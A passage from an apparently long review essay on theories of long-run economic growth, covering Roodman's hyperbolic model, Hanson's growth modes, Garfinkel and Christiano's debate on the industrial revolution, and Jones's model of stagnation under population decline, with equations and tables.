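| 1870 to 1913 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
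| 1950 to 1960 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 1960 to 1970 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 1970 to 1980 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 1980 to 1990 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 1990 to 2000 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 2000 to 2010 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 2010 to 2019 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

Growth was above the trend for a century and a half and has been below it since about 1980. The gap has mostly widened since, because the rate implied by the trend keeps rising with output while the actual rate has stayed between 3% and 4%. By 2019, the implied rate was 7.1%.

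This is why the model's date is so early. According to Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary of the longer report, the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Using the formula for the time left until a singularity, 1/(B·g), growth of 3% and a B of 0.55 give

1/(0.55 × 0.03) = 61 years

Counting from 2019, that puts the singularity in 2080. For it to come in 2047, 28 years after 2019, growth would have to be 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year, about twice the actual rate. The formula ignores drift and noise, but the result is close to the 7.1% from the full estimates.

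The model infers the growth rate from the level of output alone, not from recent growth, so it treats the slow growth of the past forty years as chance and assumes an immediate return to trend. If the slow growth has a lasting cause, the predicted date is too early even if B is correct.

### Why steady growth is hard to explain

Roodman answers the common objection that such a forecast merely extends a curve. He argues that the hyperbolic equation is a special case of the standard economic model of growth, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s. Solow's model predicts steady growth only because of an assumption about where technology and workers come from.

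In Solow's model, an economy uses labour, capital (such as machines and buildings) and technology to produce output. People consume most of the output and invest the rest in more capital. Capital alone cannot keep growth going, because each extra machine adds less than the last when the number of workers is fixed. If output varies with capital to the power 0.3, a common estimate, doubling the capital raises output by only 23%, while twice as many machines wear out each year. Long-run growth therefore depends on labour and technology. Solow assumed that both grow at constant rates, for reasons outside the model, and the economy then settles into steady growth.

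This assumption is strange over thousands of years because it implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how many people it can support or how much it invents. Roodman removes it by letting people invest output in every input, including population and technology.

He illustrates the effect with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (education and skills) and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. Suppose investment over the first generation doubles every input. With the same technology, doubling labour, capital and human capital would double output, like building a second copy of the economy. But technology also doubles, and because ideas are nonrival, both copies can use all of it. Output therefore rises to 2 × 2 = 4 units per year.

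The economy now has four times as much output to invest, so each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Because all the inputs have tripled, output rises by a factor of 3 × 3, from 4 to 36. In the next generation each input grows by 36, from 6 to 42, and output reaches 42 × 42, or 1,764. Over the three generations, output grows by factors of 4, 9 and 49. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would only have doubled each generation, to 2, 4 and 8.

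The example leaves out depreciation, which can make the economy decay instead. Roodman simulated a fuller version in which the economy starts with one unit of population. With 0.03117 units of each other input, the economy stagnates for a long time and then explodes around 1800, a date he set by choosing the starting values. With 0.03107 units, about 0.3% less, depreciation causes the economy to decay.

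Steady output is unstable because a small increase in all the inputs raises output, and so investment, by more than it raises depreciation. The surplus investment increases the inputs further. Likewise, a small decrease leads to further decreases. Steady growth is just as fragile, and requires the constants in the equations to balance exactly.

Roodman therefore thinks the steady growth of the last two centuries is the real puzzle. US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Charles Jones explains this kind of steadiness by steady population growth, which raises the number of people who can have ideas. But US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. This is weaker evidence against this explanation than it looks, since the United States also uses ideas from the rest of the world, and the number of researchers can grow faster than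 the population.

### From explosion to collapse

Infinite output is physically impossible, and Roodman shows that a model of accelerating growth does not have to predict it. The simulation above held natural resources fixed. He reran it with resources that production depletes and that renew by 0.1% a year.

At first the resources accumulate, which brings the explosion forward by about 1,000 years. But as output rises rapidly, it uses resources much faster than they can recover. Output in the model is the product of all the inputs, each raised to some power, so when resources fall towards zero, output falls too, however much technology and capital there is.

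Roodman chose the simulation's rates of renewal and depletion for illustration, not to make a forecast. People in the model keep investing and consuming in the same way as their resources run out, while real people might switch to other sources of energy or repair the damage. The simulation does show that the simpler model's reaching infinity is a poor reason to reject every model of this type.

### How much to trust the forecast

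Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047 or at any other time. He names several factors missing from the model that would matter more as growth sped up. New ideas take time to spread, but the equations assume they spread instantly. People would change how much they invest. The energy available from the sun and the earth's interior also limits production. Delays alone would not prevent output from becoming enormous, and he considers AI the most plausible way for that to happen. More generally, he concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could surge or collapse.

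Davidson takes the model seriously as an account of the distant past but only partly trusts its forecast. On the data alone, he would give more weight to recent steady growth when forecasting the next few decades, because the recent figures are better, and more weight to the long record when forecasting later dates. He also treats the surprisingly high output of the nineteenth century as evidence that growth sometimes jumps for reasons that a smooth feedback process does not capture.

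Davidson's main objection is that Roodman's theory assumes more output leads to more people, who produce more ideas, but the demographic transition broke the link between output and population in rich countries around 1880. If so, growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterwards, and growth in output per person in the leading economies has indeed been roughly constant since 1900. World growth kept rising until about 1960, which Davidson attributes to poorer countries catching up.

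Roodman's equations show how much depends on this assumption. Suppose each dollar of research adds technology in proportion to A^h, where A is the level of technology. If h is negative, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With Roodman's input shares, the economy can explode as long as h is above −9. He estimates from US data for 1930 to 2015 that h is about −3, which is well within the explosive range. At that value, each doubling of technology cuts the return on a dollar of research to an eighth.

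If population instead does not depend on output, the same formula gives a threshold of about −1.6, so an h of −3 is too low for an explosion. The pessimistic estimate of research returns is compatible with Roodman's forecast only if higher output also produces more workers and researchers. Davidson argues that advanced AI could restore that link, with machines in place of people.

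## The view that growth changes in steps

Nineteenth-century output was surprisingly high compared with what Roodman's model predicts. One explanation is that the industrial revolution changed how economies grow, so no single equation covers the periods before and after it. On this view, growth rates stay roughly constant for a very long time, jump within a few centuries or millennia, and then settle again. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, finds two such jumps in the historical record and projects a third, to an economy that doubles in weeks. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the evidence in 2020, also leans towards the view that growth jumped. But he thinks the industrial revolution had its own particular causes, which are a poor guide to whether another jump will come.

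### Hanson's growth modes

A small, fast-growing activity can raise the growth rate of a whole economy even if its own growth rate stays constant. Suppose an economy doubles every 900 years, but a sector that makes up a thousandth of it doubles every 15 years. Total output hardly changes for the first 50 years. After 150 years the sector is about as large as the rest of the economy, and 50 years later the whole economy grows at nearly the sector's rate. On a graph of growth rates over thousands of years, the change looks like a step.

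Hanson calls each period of steady growth a mode. He took De Long's estimates of world output and replaced the oldest with newer ones, based largely on genetic evidence, of about 10,000 human ancestors two million years ago and half a million by 750,000 BC. A sum of four exponential curves fit the resulting 54 figures closely. Three of the curves matched hunting, farming and industry, but the fourth, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious historical meaning. Hanson suspected it was there only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a simple sum allows.

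He therefore combined three curves with a more flexible formula from economics:

total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, and a measures how easily one replaces the other. If a is one, the total is the simple sum of x and y. The growth rate of the total is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. When the new mode is ten times as large as the old, its weight is 91% in the simple sum, 99.6% if a is 2.4, and only 55% if a is 0.094.

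Those last two values are Hanson's estimates for the arrival of farming and of industry. Farming took over quickly because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. The transition to industry was gradual because better farming freed workers for factories, and factories improved farming.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Faster than the mode before | Doublings of output |
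|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | (start of series) | – | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | over 9.2 |

The date of 2020 looks odd for the industrial revolution, but it marks when the economy was halfway between the two modes, so much of what we call industry belongs to the old one. At that point, output in the formula doubles about every 12.5 years, or grows by 5.7% a year, with the growth rate still rising. Actual growth from 2010 to 2019 was 3.5%, and it had been higher in the 1960s. Some of the gap comes from the data. Hanson used De Long's preferred series, which is adjusted for new kinds of goods and rises 37-fold over the twentieth century, about twice as much as the unadjusted figures. But the adjustment does not obviously explain why growth stopped rising, so Hanson's preferred model has the same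 difficulty with recent decades as Roodman's.

By Hanson's measure, this model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. His formula has an advantage, because it has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has at most three. He also refitted both his models to the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the next century with the actual 37-fold rise. The simple sum predicted a 35-fold rise, but his preferred formula predicted only a 22-fold rise, because it put the halfway point in 2060. That formula did give almost the same final doubling time as before, 6.4 years, and Hanson concludes that his models estimate growth rates better than dates.

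### Projecting the next mode

Hanson's simplest explanation for why the economy didn't grow this fast earlier is that each mode needs an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. Another possibility is that a larger economy produces more attempts at finding a new mode. In both cases a transition becomes likely after a certain amount of growth, however many years that takes, so Hanson measures the length of a mode in doublings of output.

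He assumes that the next mode will be faster than industry by about the same factor as in past transitions. He takes two such factors from economic history and a third from treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, so the hunting mode grew about 150 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three factors gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

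The estimated dates for the next transition are much less consistent. If industry had lasted only as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the transition would have come in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the transition would come in 2072. Hanson also counted the doublings of each mode's own curve instead of total output, and got 2067, 2075 and 2120.

The predicted speed of the next era also depends on the model. A simple sum of four exponentials gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. In an early version of the forecast, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson expected a doubling time between one month and four years, with the transition coming within about 50 years. In 2008 he wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that the economy would double in a week to a month if the old pattern held.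 In the abstract of the forecast's final version, he concludes only that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. Others accept the same three eras but expect a smaller jump. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) projects growth of at least 10% a year, which implies a doubling time measured in years.

The narrow range of one to two weeks comes from only three ratios, one of which is not about an economy. Another depends on when the hunting era began. If the same growth from 10,000 people to 4 million took 300,000 years, roughly the age of our species, instead of two million, the doubling time for hunting would be about 35,000 years, and growth under farming would be only 38 times as fast. If growth after the industrial era sped up by the same factor, its doubling time would be about nine weeks.

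As Holden Karnofsky points out in *A note on historical economic growth*, there is also no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a pattern. He calls Hanson's projection a best guess at what would happen if they did.

Taken at face value, though, the steps accelerate about as sharply as a hyperbola. Output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times. For farming, the figures are 7.6 and 7.2. A smooth curve with the same overall rise in output and growth rate would have a scale exponent, B, of about 0.9, which is closer to Kremer's estimate than to Roodman's.

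Growth in steps can even produce a singularity. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman pointed out that the mode after Hanson's next one could arrive within days and double output in seconds. If every future mode lasted nine doublings and was 144 times as fast as the one before, the next mode would last about 20 weeks, the one after it about a day, and the infinite series would end within five months of the next mode's start. Hanson instead expects physical limits to stop the process, probably within a few decades of the next transition. Even a mode that doubled output only every two years, for twenty doublings, would be over in forty years.

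### The industrial revolution as a one-time transition

Garfinkel's version does not use regular ratios. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* he argues that the figures for the distant past are too unreliable to show whether growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution. He thinks it was not, mostly for reasons drawn from economic history.

Energy is the clearest difference between the two periods. Before the nineteenth century, almost all the energy people used came from plants, as food for workers, fodder for animals or wood for fires. Wind and water supplied some, but a waterwheel could power only what stood next to it. The amount of fertile land therefore limited how much people could make and move, as well as eat. Coal, and later ways of storing and transmitting energy, removed that limit.

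Over roughly the same few centuries, trade networks expanded, more people learned to read, financial and legal institutions developed, and organised research began to matter for growth. Garfinkel thinks these changes reinforced one another, and gives the economic historian Robert Allen's account of Britain as an example. According to Allen, expanding trade created a boom in English textiles, which raised wages. High wages made it worth inventing machines to save labour, and Britain's accessible coal made those machines cheap to run. Work in trade and manufacturing also encouraged literacy and numeracy. Together, these conditions made steam power and systematic research profitable, perhaps for the first time anywhere. New technology then raised productivity and wages, which encouraged more invention, and the process spread to other countries.

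If population were the main cause, it would be hard to explain why the Industrial Revolution started in Britain. China had about 30 times as many people and a similar level of development, but historians generally think it made very little technical progress in the same period. Kremer's point that ideas spread between countries explains how a small country can be rich, but not why so many of the key inventions came from Britain.

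China had also grown quickly before without industrialising. The atlas Kremer used shows its population doubling between 1000 and 1200, and by one estimate it was already making about as much iron and steel in 1000 as Europe did in 1700. Its population surged again after potatoes and maize arrived from the Americas, because both grow on land too poor for rice or wheat. Yet Garfinkel cites estimates that Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and that income per person fell by a quarter. He concludes that population can grow rapidly for centuries without much innovation.

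South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of the two countries' history, and their difference in population cannot explain the gap. Bad institutions can evidently hold growth back for decades, and growth can speed up once they are removed. Garfinkel suggests that every country before 1800 may have faced similar barriers.

### What theories of the transition predict

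The economic historian Joel Mokyr also describes a transition to a new pattern of growth. In his account, earlier inventions such as the water mill and the printing press each transformed an industry, but progress then slowed. Until then, growth depended more on trade and better markets than on technology. From the eighteenth century, scientific and practical knowledge began to advance each other, and invention became continuous. Mokyr thinks this process is still gaining strength, but neither his account nor Allen's requires another jump in the growth rate.

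Unified growth theory is an attempt to explain poverty before 1800, the take-off and the demographic transition with one set of equations. In the best-known model, by Oded Galor and David Weil, technology improves slowly at first, and faster as population grows. Eventually it improves fast enough to bring on the demographic transition, in which families become smaller and better educated. Educated workers then improve technology faster still, and income per person takes off. The acceleration is gradual for thousands of years, as in Kremer's model, but it leads to a distinct change in how people live. Technical progress then speeds up, holds steady or slows depending on how population changes, as in Kremer's full model.

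A model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott does not rely on such feedback from population. It has two ways of producing goods, one that depends on land and one that does not. Both improve at steady rates, but nobody uses the second until it becomes productive enough to be profitable. The economy then moves from the first to the second and settles into the steady growth of Solow's model. This transition happens only once because the model has no third method.

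*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) combines the historians' explanations with one based on population. In its model, more people produce more ideas, and institutions determine how much inventors earn from them. In Jones's simulations, the rise in inventors' share of output was the most important cause of the change to modern growth.

Some people expect the transition to reverse. One reader of Garfinkel's essay suggested that there may be a limited number of transformative inventions, and that we made most of them in the past 200 years. Growth would fall back towards zero as the rest ran out. Anton Howes, a historian of invention, added that each improvement has a limited effect. Tractors, for example, raise output only until every suitable farm has one. On his account, growth looks steady only because new improvements keep arriving, and there is no theoretical guarantee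 that they will.

### The dispute over priors

The early data cannot settle the matter, so much depends on priors, meaning how plausible each theory is before seeing the figures. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated the point with Garfinkel in the comments on the essay, starts from Roodman's model of noisy acceleration. He agrees that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very unreliable, but thinks that ignoring them mostly leaves us with our priors, which in his view favour continuous acceleration.

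His main argument is that a theory of three exponential modes has too many constants. It needs a growth rate for each mode, and dates or sizes to join them, so some version will fit almost any history that speeds up. Even if modes and smooth acceleration seem equally likely at the start, the probability of the first is spread over many more versions, so each version deserves less. Roodman's equation has only four constants, including the one for the size of the shocks.

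Christiano also argues that three separate exponentials fit the period after 1500 very badly. The data for this period are the best we have, and they show the growth rate rising over several centuries, whereas a simple switch between exponentials would produce one constant rate and then another. Hanson's formula allows for this with an extra constant that makes the transition slow. Christiano adds that if we distrust ancient population figures as guesswork, we should also distrust the traditional division of history into revolutions, which is the main reason to consider three modes.

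Garfinkel replies that he is not committed to exactly exponential growth. He thinks growth in each era was more likely irregular, with a rough upper limit that depended on how people lived. A transition between eras could easily take a few centuries and follow no neat curve, especially as it spread around the world. The arrival of American crops in Europe and Asia after 1500 was also unusual, and it raised population for reasons that may have little to do with the long-run trend.

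More generally, Garfinkel doubts that one equation with fixed constants could describe foragers, farmers and factory workers. Foragers who move around cannot accumulate much capital, and human evolution may have been the main cause of growth for most of the foraging era. Farmers grew richer by clearing land, breeding better crops and keeping more animals. Growth was faster in 1950 than in 10,000 BC, and he thinks that attributing this mainly to there being more people to have ideas leaves out most of what historians consider important.

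Christiano accepts part of this. He thinks farming could have caused a real break, because the food people grew could increase quickly while the food they found did not. But he is not persuaded by the long list of differences between farming and industrial societies. If growth depends on seven separate factors, they should change at different times and produce a smooth rise, unless something made them change together. Garfinkel answers that they did change together and that accounts like Allen's give some idea of why, though he admits that none is fully satisfying.

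They also disagree about what Britain's early lead implies. A noisy model of acceleration does not predict which country will industrialise first or exactly when. Christiano estimates that Roodman's model, starting from the year 1000, would give a standard deviation of 500 to 1,000 years for the date of the industrial revolution. China could then have followed a few centuries after Britain without contradicting the model. This uncertainty answers the historians' objection to the acceleration view, but it also makes the timing of the industrial revolution very weak evidence for that view.

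Garfinkel, who had mostly tested whether B equals one, accepted Roodman's point that it need only be above zero. But a positive B on the full record does not rule out a single jump in the growth rate, because a regression would also find a positive B for an economy that did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew steadily at 2% a year. Garfinkel would therefore look only at data from before the industrial revolution, where Kremer's theory predicts a rising growth rate and the single-transition theory does not.

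Roodman replies that a smooth curve's errors can distinguish a sudden jump from random shocks. If growth jumped, it would be below the curve for a long period and then above it, while random shocks would leave no such pattern. This is a fair test, but his own model does not clearly pass it, since it underpredicts growth in the nineteenth century and overpredicts it in recent decades. He grants that growth may accelerate in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past.

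He objects that the step view lacks a theory of why the steps happen. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials means that the beginnings of industry existed two million years ago and have grown at a fixed rate ever since. Growth then depends on the date, not on what people have or know. *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, by Day and Walter, avoids this problem with a model in which population, technology and social infrastructure interact, and an economy can switch to a new phase or collapse. They work out the probability that one phase will lead to another and show that the model can produce realistic histories, though this is easier than passing a statistical test against the actual one.

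### The chance of another acceleration

Hanson's three growth modes contain about 26 doublings of output and two transitions, which implies roughly an 8% chance of a transition per doubling. At recent growth rates, output would double 3.7 more times by 2100, giving a 25% chance of a new mode this century. Because this estimate rests on only two transitions, its 95% range runs from about 3% to 65%. The estimate changes even more if the rate is calculated per year instead of per doubling, since two transitions in two million years would give less than one chance in ten thousand by 2100.

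Christiano prefers to count in doublings. He thinks growth accelerates at random, on a timescale set by the current doubling time, so each doubling has a significant chance of bringing an acceleration. He lowers that chance somewhat because growth has been slow for decades. His overall conclusion from history is "maybe, maybe not", which he considers an important change from assuming the future will resemble the recent past.

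Garfinkel reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He thinks that someone who was sure growth had jumped twice should give better than even odds to at least one more jump, though he sets no deadline. Those odds are lower than the near-certainty of Roodman's model, but they are far from a forecast of steady growth. If the industrial revolution instead happened because barriers that no longer exist were removed, it is weak evidence for or against another jump. Karnofsky argues that this century could be unusually important, and says his case would be only somewhat weaker if growth changed in steps.

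All these odds per doubling assume that output keeps doubling, and Hanson himself now doubts that it will. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* he argues that innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, which will shrink after population peaks. He estimates how much innovation is left by adding up all the output of a shrinking economy. If an economy had been doubling every D years and then starts to halve every H years, its total future output equals what it would have produced in

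T = D·log₂(1 + H/D)

more years of growth. Hanson takes D as 24 years. If women have 1.48 children on average, population halves in about 60 years, and using that for H gives a T of 43 years. He also assumes about 30 more years of growth before the decline begins, for a total of 73 years' worth of innovation at the old rate. Other fertility rates give between 58 and 92 years.

That leaves about three more doublings' worth of innovation in which to find a new growth mode. Hanson thinks human-level AI could keep the economy growing if it becomes cheap enough in time, but he expects this to be difficult. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he writes that he used to imagine a rapidly growing world by default, and now imagines several centuries of economic decline, starting in about 40 years.

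## The view that a shrinking population brings growth to an end

Hanson's forecast of a long decline assumes that a smaller economy innovates less. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose equation Kremer used, works out the effect on living standards in *The End of Economic Growth* (2022). If population falls at a steady rate, technology and income per person rise towards a ceiling while the population shrinks towards zero. Jones uses the same theory that explains the past acceleration, but assumes that population no longer grows when technology improves.

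### The semi-endogenous growth model

Jones uses a semi-endogenous growth model, in which long-run growth comes from new ideas and depends on growth in the number of researchers. As before, A is the level of technology and P is population. Land no longer limits production, so output is A·P and income per person is simply A. In the simplest version everyone works and occasionally has a useful idea, and technology improves according to

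growth rate of technology = r·P^λ·A^(−β)

Here r is research productivity. The exponent λ measures how much more research a larger population produces, and is below one if people duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Kremer's simple model, λ is one and β is zero. Jones relies on case studies of research in which β is about 3 if λ is one and about 2 if λ is 0.75. When β is 3, doubling the level of technology cuts its growth rate to an eighth unless the population also grows.

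Growth can stay steady only if P^λ rises as fast as A^β. If population grows at a rate n, this requires

growth rate of technology = (λ/β)·n

so long-run growth is proportional to population growth. With β at 3 and λ at one, a population growing by 1% a year supports income growth of only 0.33%. To keep income growing by 1%, the number of researchers would have to rise by 3% a year. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, reach a similar conclusion with a model that includes capital and research spending. In their model, putting more people into research raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate.

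For much of history the population growth rate, n, tended to rise, as in Kremer's model, but people can only reproduce so fast. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses this limit to explain why economic growth has never accelerated without limit, since the model caps it at a rate fairly close to the maximum rate of population growth.

It is less clear that one set of constants can explain both the past and the future. In this notation, Kremer's formula for the scale exponent is

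B = λ − β·(1−a)

where 1 − a is landowners' share of output. With β at 3, λ at one and a share of one-third, B is zero, so growth in the Malthusian economy would have been steady instead of accelerating. With β at 2 and λ at 0.75, B is only 0.08. To explain the historical acceleration, either ideas must once have been easier to find than modern data suggest, or land must have mattered less. Kremer did consider one-third generous, and with a share of one-fifth the first pair of values gives a B of 0.4. Jones's prediction of stagnation is less sensitive, because it holds even when β is zero.

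### The ceiling on knowledge

Suppose population starts at P₀ and falls at a constant rate η, so that after t years

P = P₀·e^(−ηt)

Let A₀ be the starting level of technology and g₀ its starting growth rate, which equals r·P₀^λ·A₀^(−β). Putting the shrinking population into the equation for technology and moving the A terms to one side gives

A^(β−1)·dA = r·P₀^λ·e^(−ληt)·dt

Integrating both sides from time zero gives

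A = A₀·[1 + (β·g₀/(λ·η))·(1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

The exponential term shrinks to nothing as t increases, so technology approaches a finite level:

A* = A₀·(1 + β·g₀/(λ·η))^(1/β)

If β = 3 and λ = 1, with technology initially growing by 1% a year and population falling by 1% a year, the ceiling on income per person is (1 + 3)^(1/3), or 1.59, times its level when the decline began. GWP also depends on the number of people, so it is flat at first and has fallen by almost half after a century.

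The ceiling exists because a shrinking population can do only a limited amount of thinking in total. A population that falls by 1% a year forever will live only as many person-years as a constant population of the same initial size lives in 100 years. The constant population would reach 1.59 after exactly 100 years and then rise past it. The next table shows income per person as a multiple of its starting level, with the same β, λ and g₀.

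| Years from now | Population grows 1% a year | Population constant | Population falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 2.72 | 1.91 | 1.53 |
| 500 | 7.62 | 2.52 | 1.58 |
| Ceiling | none | none | 1.59 |

Jones distinguishes between a small population and a shrinking one. In his model, a constant population of any size keeps adding ideas, so income rises without limit, but very slowly. The first doubling of income takes 233 years and the second takes another 1,867, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling is shorter than the last. The model therefore rules out a growth singularity if population levels off, and if population declines, income also has a ceiling.

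How high the ceiling is depends on the constants and on how fast population falls. Here g₀ is again 1%:

| β | λ | Yearly fall in population | Ceiling (multiple of starting level) | Years to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1% | 1.59 | 49 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5% | 1.91 | 86 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1% | 1.91 | 73 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5% | 2.52 | 133 |
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 2.72 | 97 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 7.39 | 252 |

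When β is zero, ideas never get harder to find, and the ceiling becomes A₀·e^(g₀/(λη)). Jones gives halfway times of 85 to 133 years for the two cases with positive β and about 250 years for the case where β is zero. He attributes them to a 1% annual population decline, but his formula gives these times only for a 0.5% decline. At 1%, the halfway times are considerably shorter.

Jones also assumes that people never lose knowledge. If they lost it at a steady rate, living standards would eventually fall instead of levelling off.

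### Hanson, Spears and Geruso

Hanson reaches the same conclusion by considering the size of the economy. Innovators try the easiest ideas first, which slows progress, but a larger and richer economy can pursue more ideas. He thinks these effects have roughly balanced. In *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that innovation "grinds to a halt" when the economy shrinks.

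One reader objected that innovation would slow but not stop. Hanson answered that total innovation depends on all economic activity so far. In an economy that shrinks exponentially, each year adds a smaller fraction to that total, and the fraction falls toward zero. He also added capital to Jones's model and got the same result. He thinks a real economy might do worse than the equations imply, because it would lose economies of scale and keep repairing complex old systems that a growing economy would replace.

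The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso make the case for a general audience in their book *After the Spike* (2025). In an interview, *Making the Case for People* (Oppenheimer 2025), Spears uses antibiotics to explain nonrival ideas. A sick child uses up the pill, but not its formula or the germ theory of disease behind it. He doubts that we would have the same knowledge today if world population had stayed at its 1800 level of one billion.

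Mounk, in *Dean Spears & Michael Geruso on Why We Need More People*, suggested that two billion affluent people might discover about as much as ten billion. Figures like Michelangelo could contribute to many fields partly because they had so little competition. Geruso replied that the easy discoveries are gone, and that mRNA vaccines drew on decades of specialised work in several countries. The book *After the Spike*, in a passage quoted in Goodreads' *After the Spike Quotes*, argues that progress would depend on population size even if everyone were equally unexceptional. Mounk added, in support of Geruso's view, that fewer customers would make many inventions unprofitable.

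The antibiotics example supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, but it does not show that progress would ever stop. Spears and Geruso want population to stabilise, not to grow forever. In Jones's model, a stable population would remove the ceiling, though growth would still fade. Geruso calculates that at 1.5 children per woman, population would fall by 10% every decade, close to the rate in the worked example.

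A reader of *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* questioned whether slower progress would be a loss, since half as many people making half as many discoveries each year would still make the same progress per year of human life. This is a reasonable objection to measuring progress per calendar year, but it does not remove the ceiling on progress.

### Education, talent and the share of people in research

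US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s, much faster than population growth alone could explain. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) divides this growth roughly as follows:

| Source | Percentage points a year | Why it cannot continue forever |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | Lifetimes are limited |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
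| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 | It ends when nothing is misallocated |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | It lasts only while population grows |

More than 80% of growth therefore came from sources that *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) calls "inherently temporary". The split between research share and population is uncertain because Jones assumes that λ/β, the ratio of technology growth to research growth, is one-third and infers the rest. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) gets a similar ratio, 0.38, by dividing technology growth of 1.61% a year by research growth of 4.2%.

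More education per person could partly offset a fall in population. Estimates typically suggest that an extra year of school raises a worker's productivity by 5% to 7%. To offset a 1% annual fall in population, average schooling would have to rise by a year every five to seven years. In the United States it rose by slightly less than a year per decade during the twentieth century, from 4 years to 13, and has since levelled off.

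Education could sustain growth indefinitely only if children whose parents had twice as much human capital learned twice as much in each hour of school. Jones finds essentially no evidence that this happens. In *Baby Bust* (Gilson 2022), he says it is hard to imagine one highly educated person making up for a billion people.

The world could also gain researchers by drawing on untapped talent. It has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers by official counts, or one or two for every thousand people. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined. Jones suggests that development could multiply the number of researchers by three or seven, which would eventually raise income by 44% or 91%. If half of that gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

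Women made up less than 12% of US inventors in 2016. One estimate is that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to growth for a century. Children from poor neighbourhoods are also less likely to become inventors than other children with the same maths scores, partly because they rarely meet inventors.

These gains raise the ceiling but do not remove it. If the number of researchers tripled at once, g₀ would triple, and the ceiling in the worked example would rise from 1.59 to 2.15. A sevenfold increase would raise it to 2.80.

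A rising research share did even more in the past. In Jones's 1999 model of the industrial revolution, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, and existing knowledge for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from the larger share of resources going to inventors.

The share of people who do research cannot rise forever, but the limit may be far away. Jones infers that the US share has grown by about 2% a year. At that rate, the world's share would take about two centuries to rise from 0.15% to 10%. During that time, even if the population fell by 1% a year, the number of researchers would grow by about 1% a year, enough for income to grow by roughly a third of a percent a year.

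In the rich countries of the OECD, growth in research employment has already slowed, from 4.1% a year in 1981–2003 to 2.8% in 2003–2018. Including China and Russia in the count removes most of the slowdown, though some Chinese research may be catching up with existing knowledge instead of extending it.

### Models in which growth survives

Some economists have found ways for income to keep growing as population falls. In a 2017 model by Sasaki and Hoshida, people leave research and technical progress stops, but fewer people share the same machines, so each has more to work with. The result requires machines that never wear out. Jones points out that capital typically loses at least 3% to 5% of its value a year, while population is likely to fall by 1% or less. Machines would then wear out faster than the population shrank, and capital per person would settle at a constant level.

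Land does not wear out in the same way, but it helps only if it can replace people almost without limit. Jones asks whether a Robinson Crusoe with the whole earth to himself would really be extremely rich.

In another group of models, growth does not require a growing population. A larger population spreads its research over more kinds of products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same and each product improves at a steady rate. If the number of products also shrank with the population, growth could continue indefinitely. Jones objects that ideas also seem to get harder to find within individual products and firms, contrary to what these models assume.

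Growth could also last if existing knowledge made research much easier. If λ is one and g₀ equals η, a β of −1 would keep technology growing at a constant rate despite the falling population, and a lower β would make it explode. The case studies Jones relies on find a positive β.

Jones also names possibilities outside the model. Medicine might reduce mortality to zero, groups with large families might come to dominate the population, or AI might produce enough ideas without more people. Unlike schooling and the research share, these have no built-in limit.

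### Empty Planet and Expanding Cosmos

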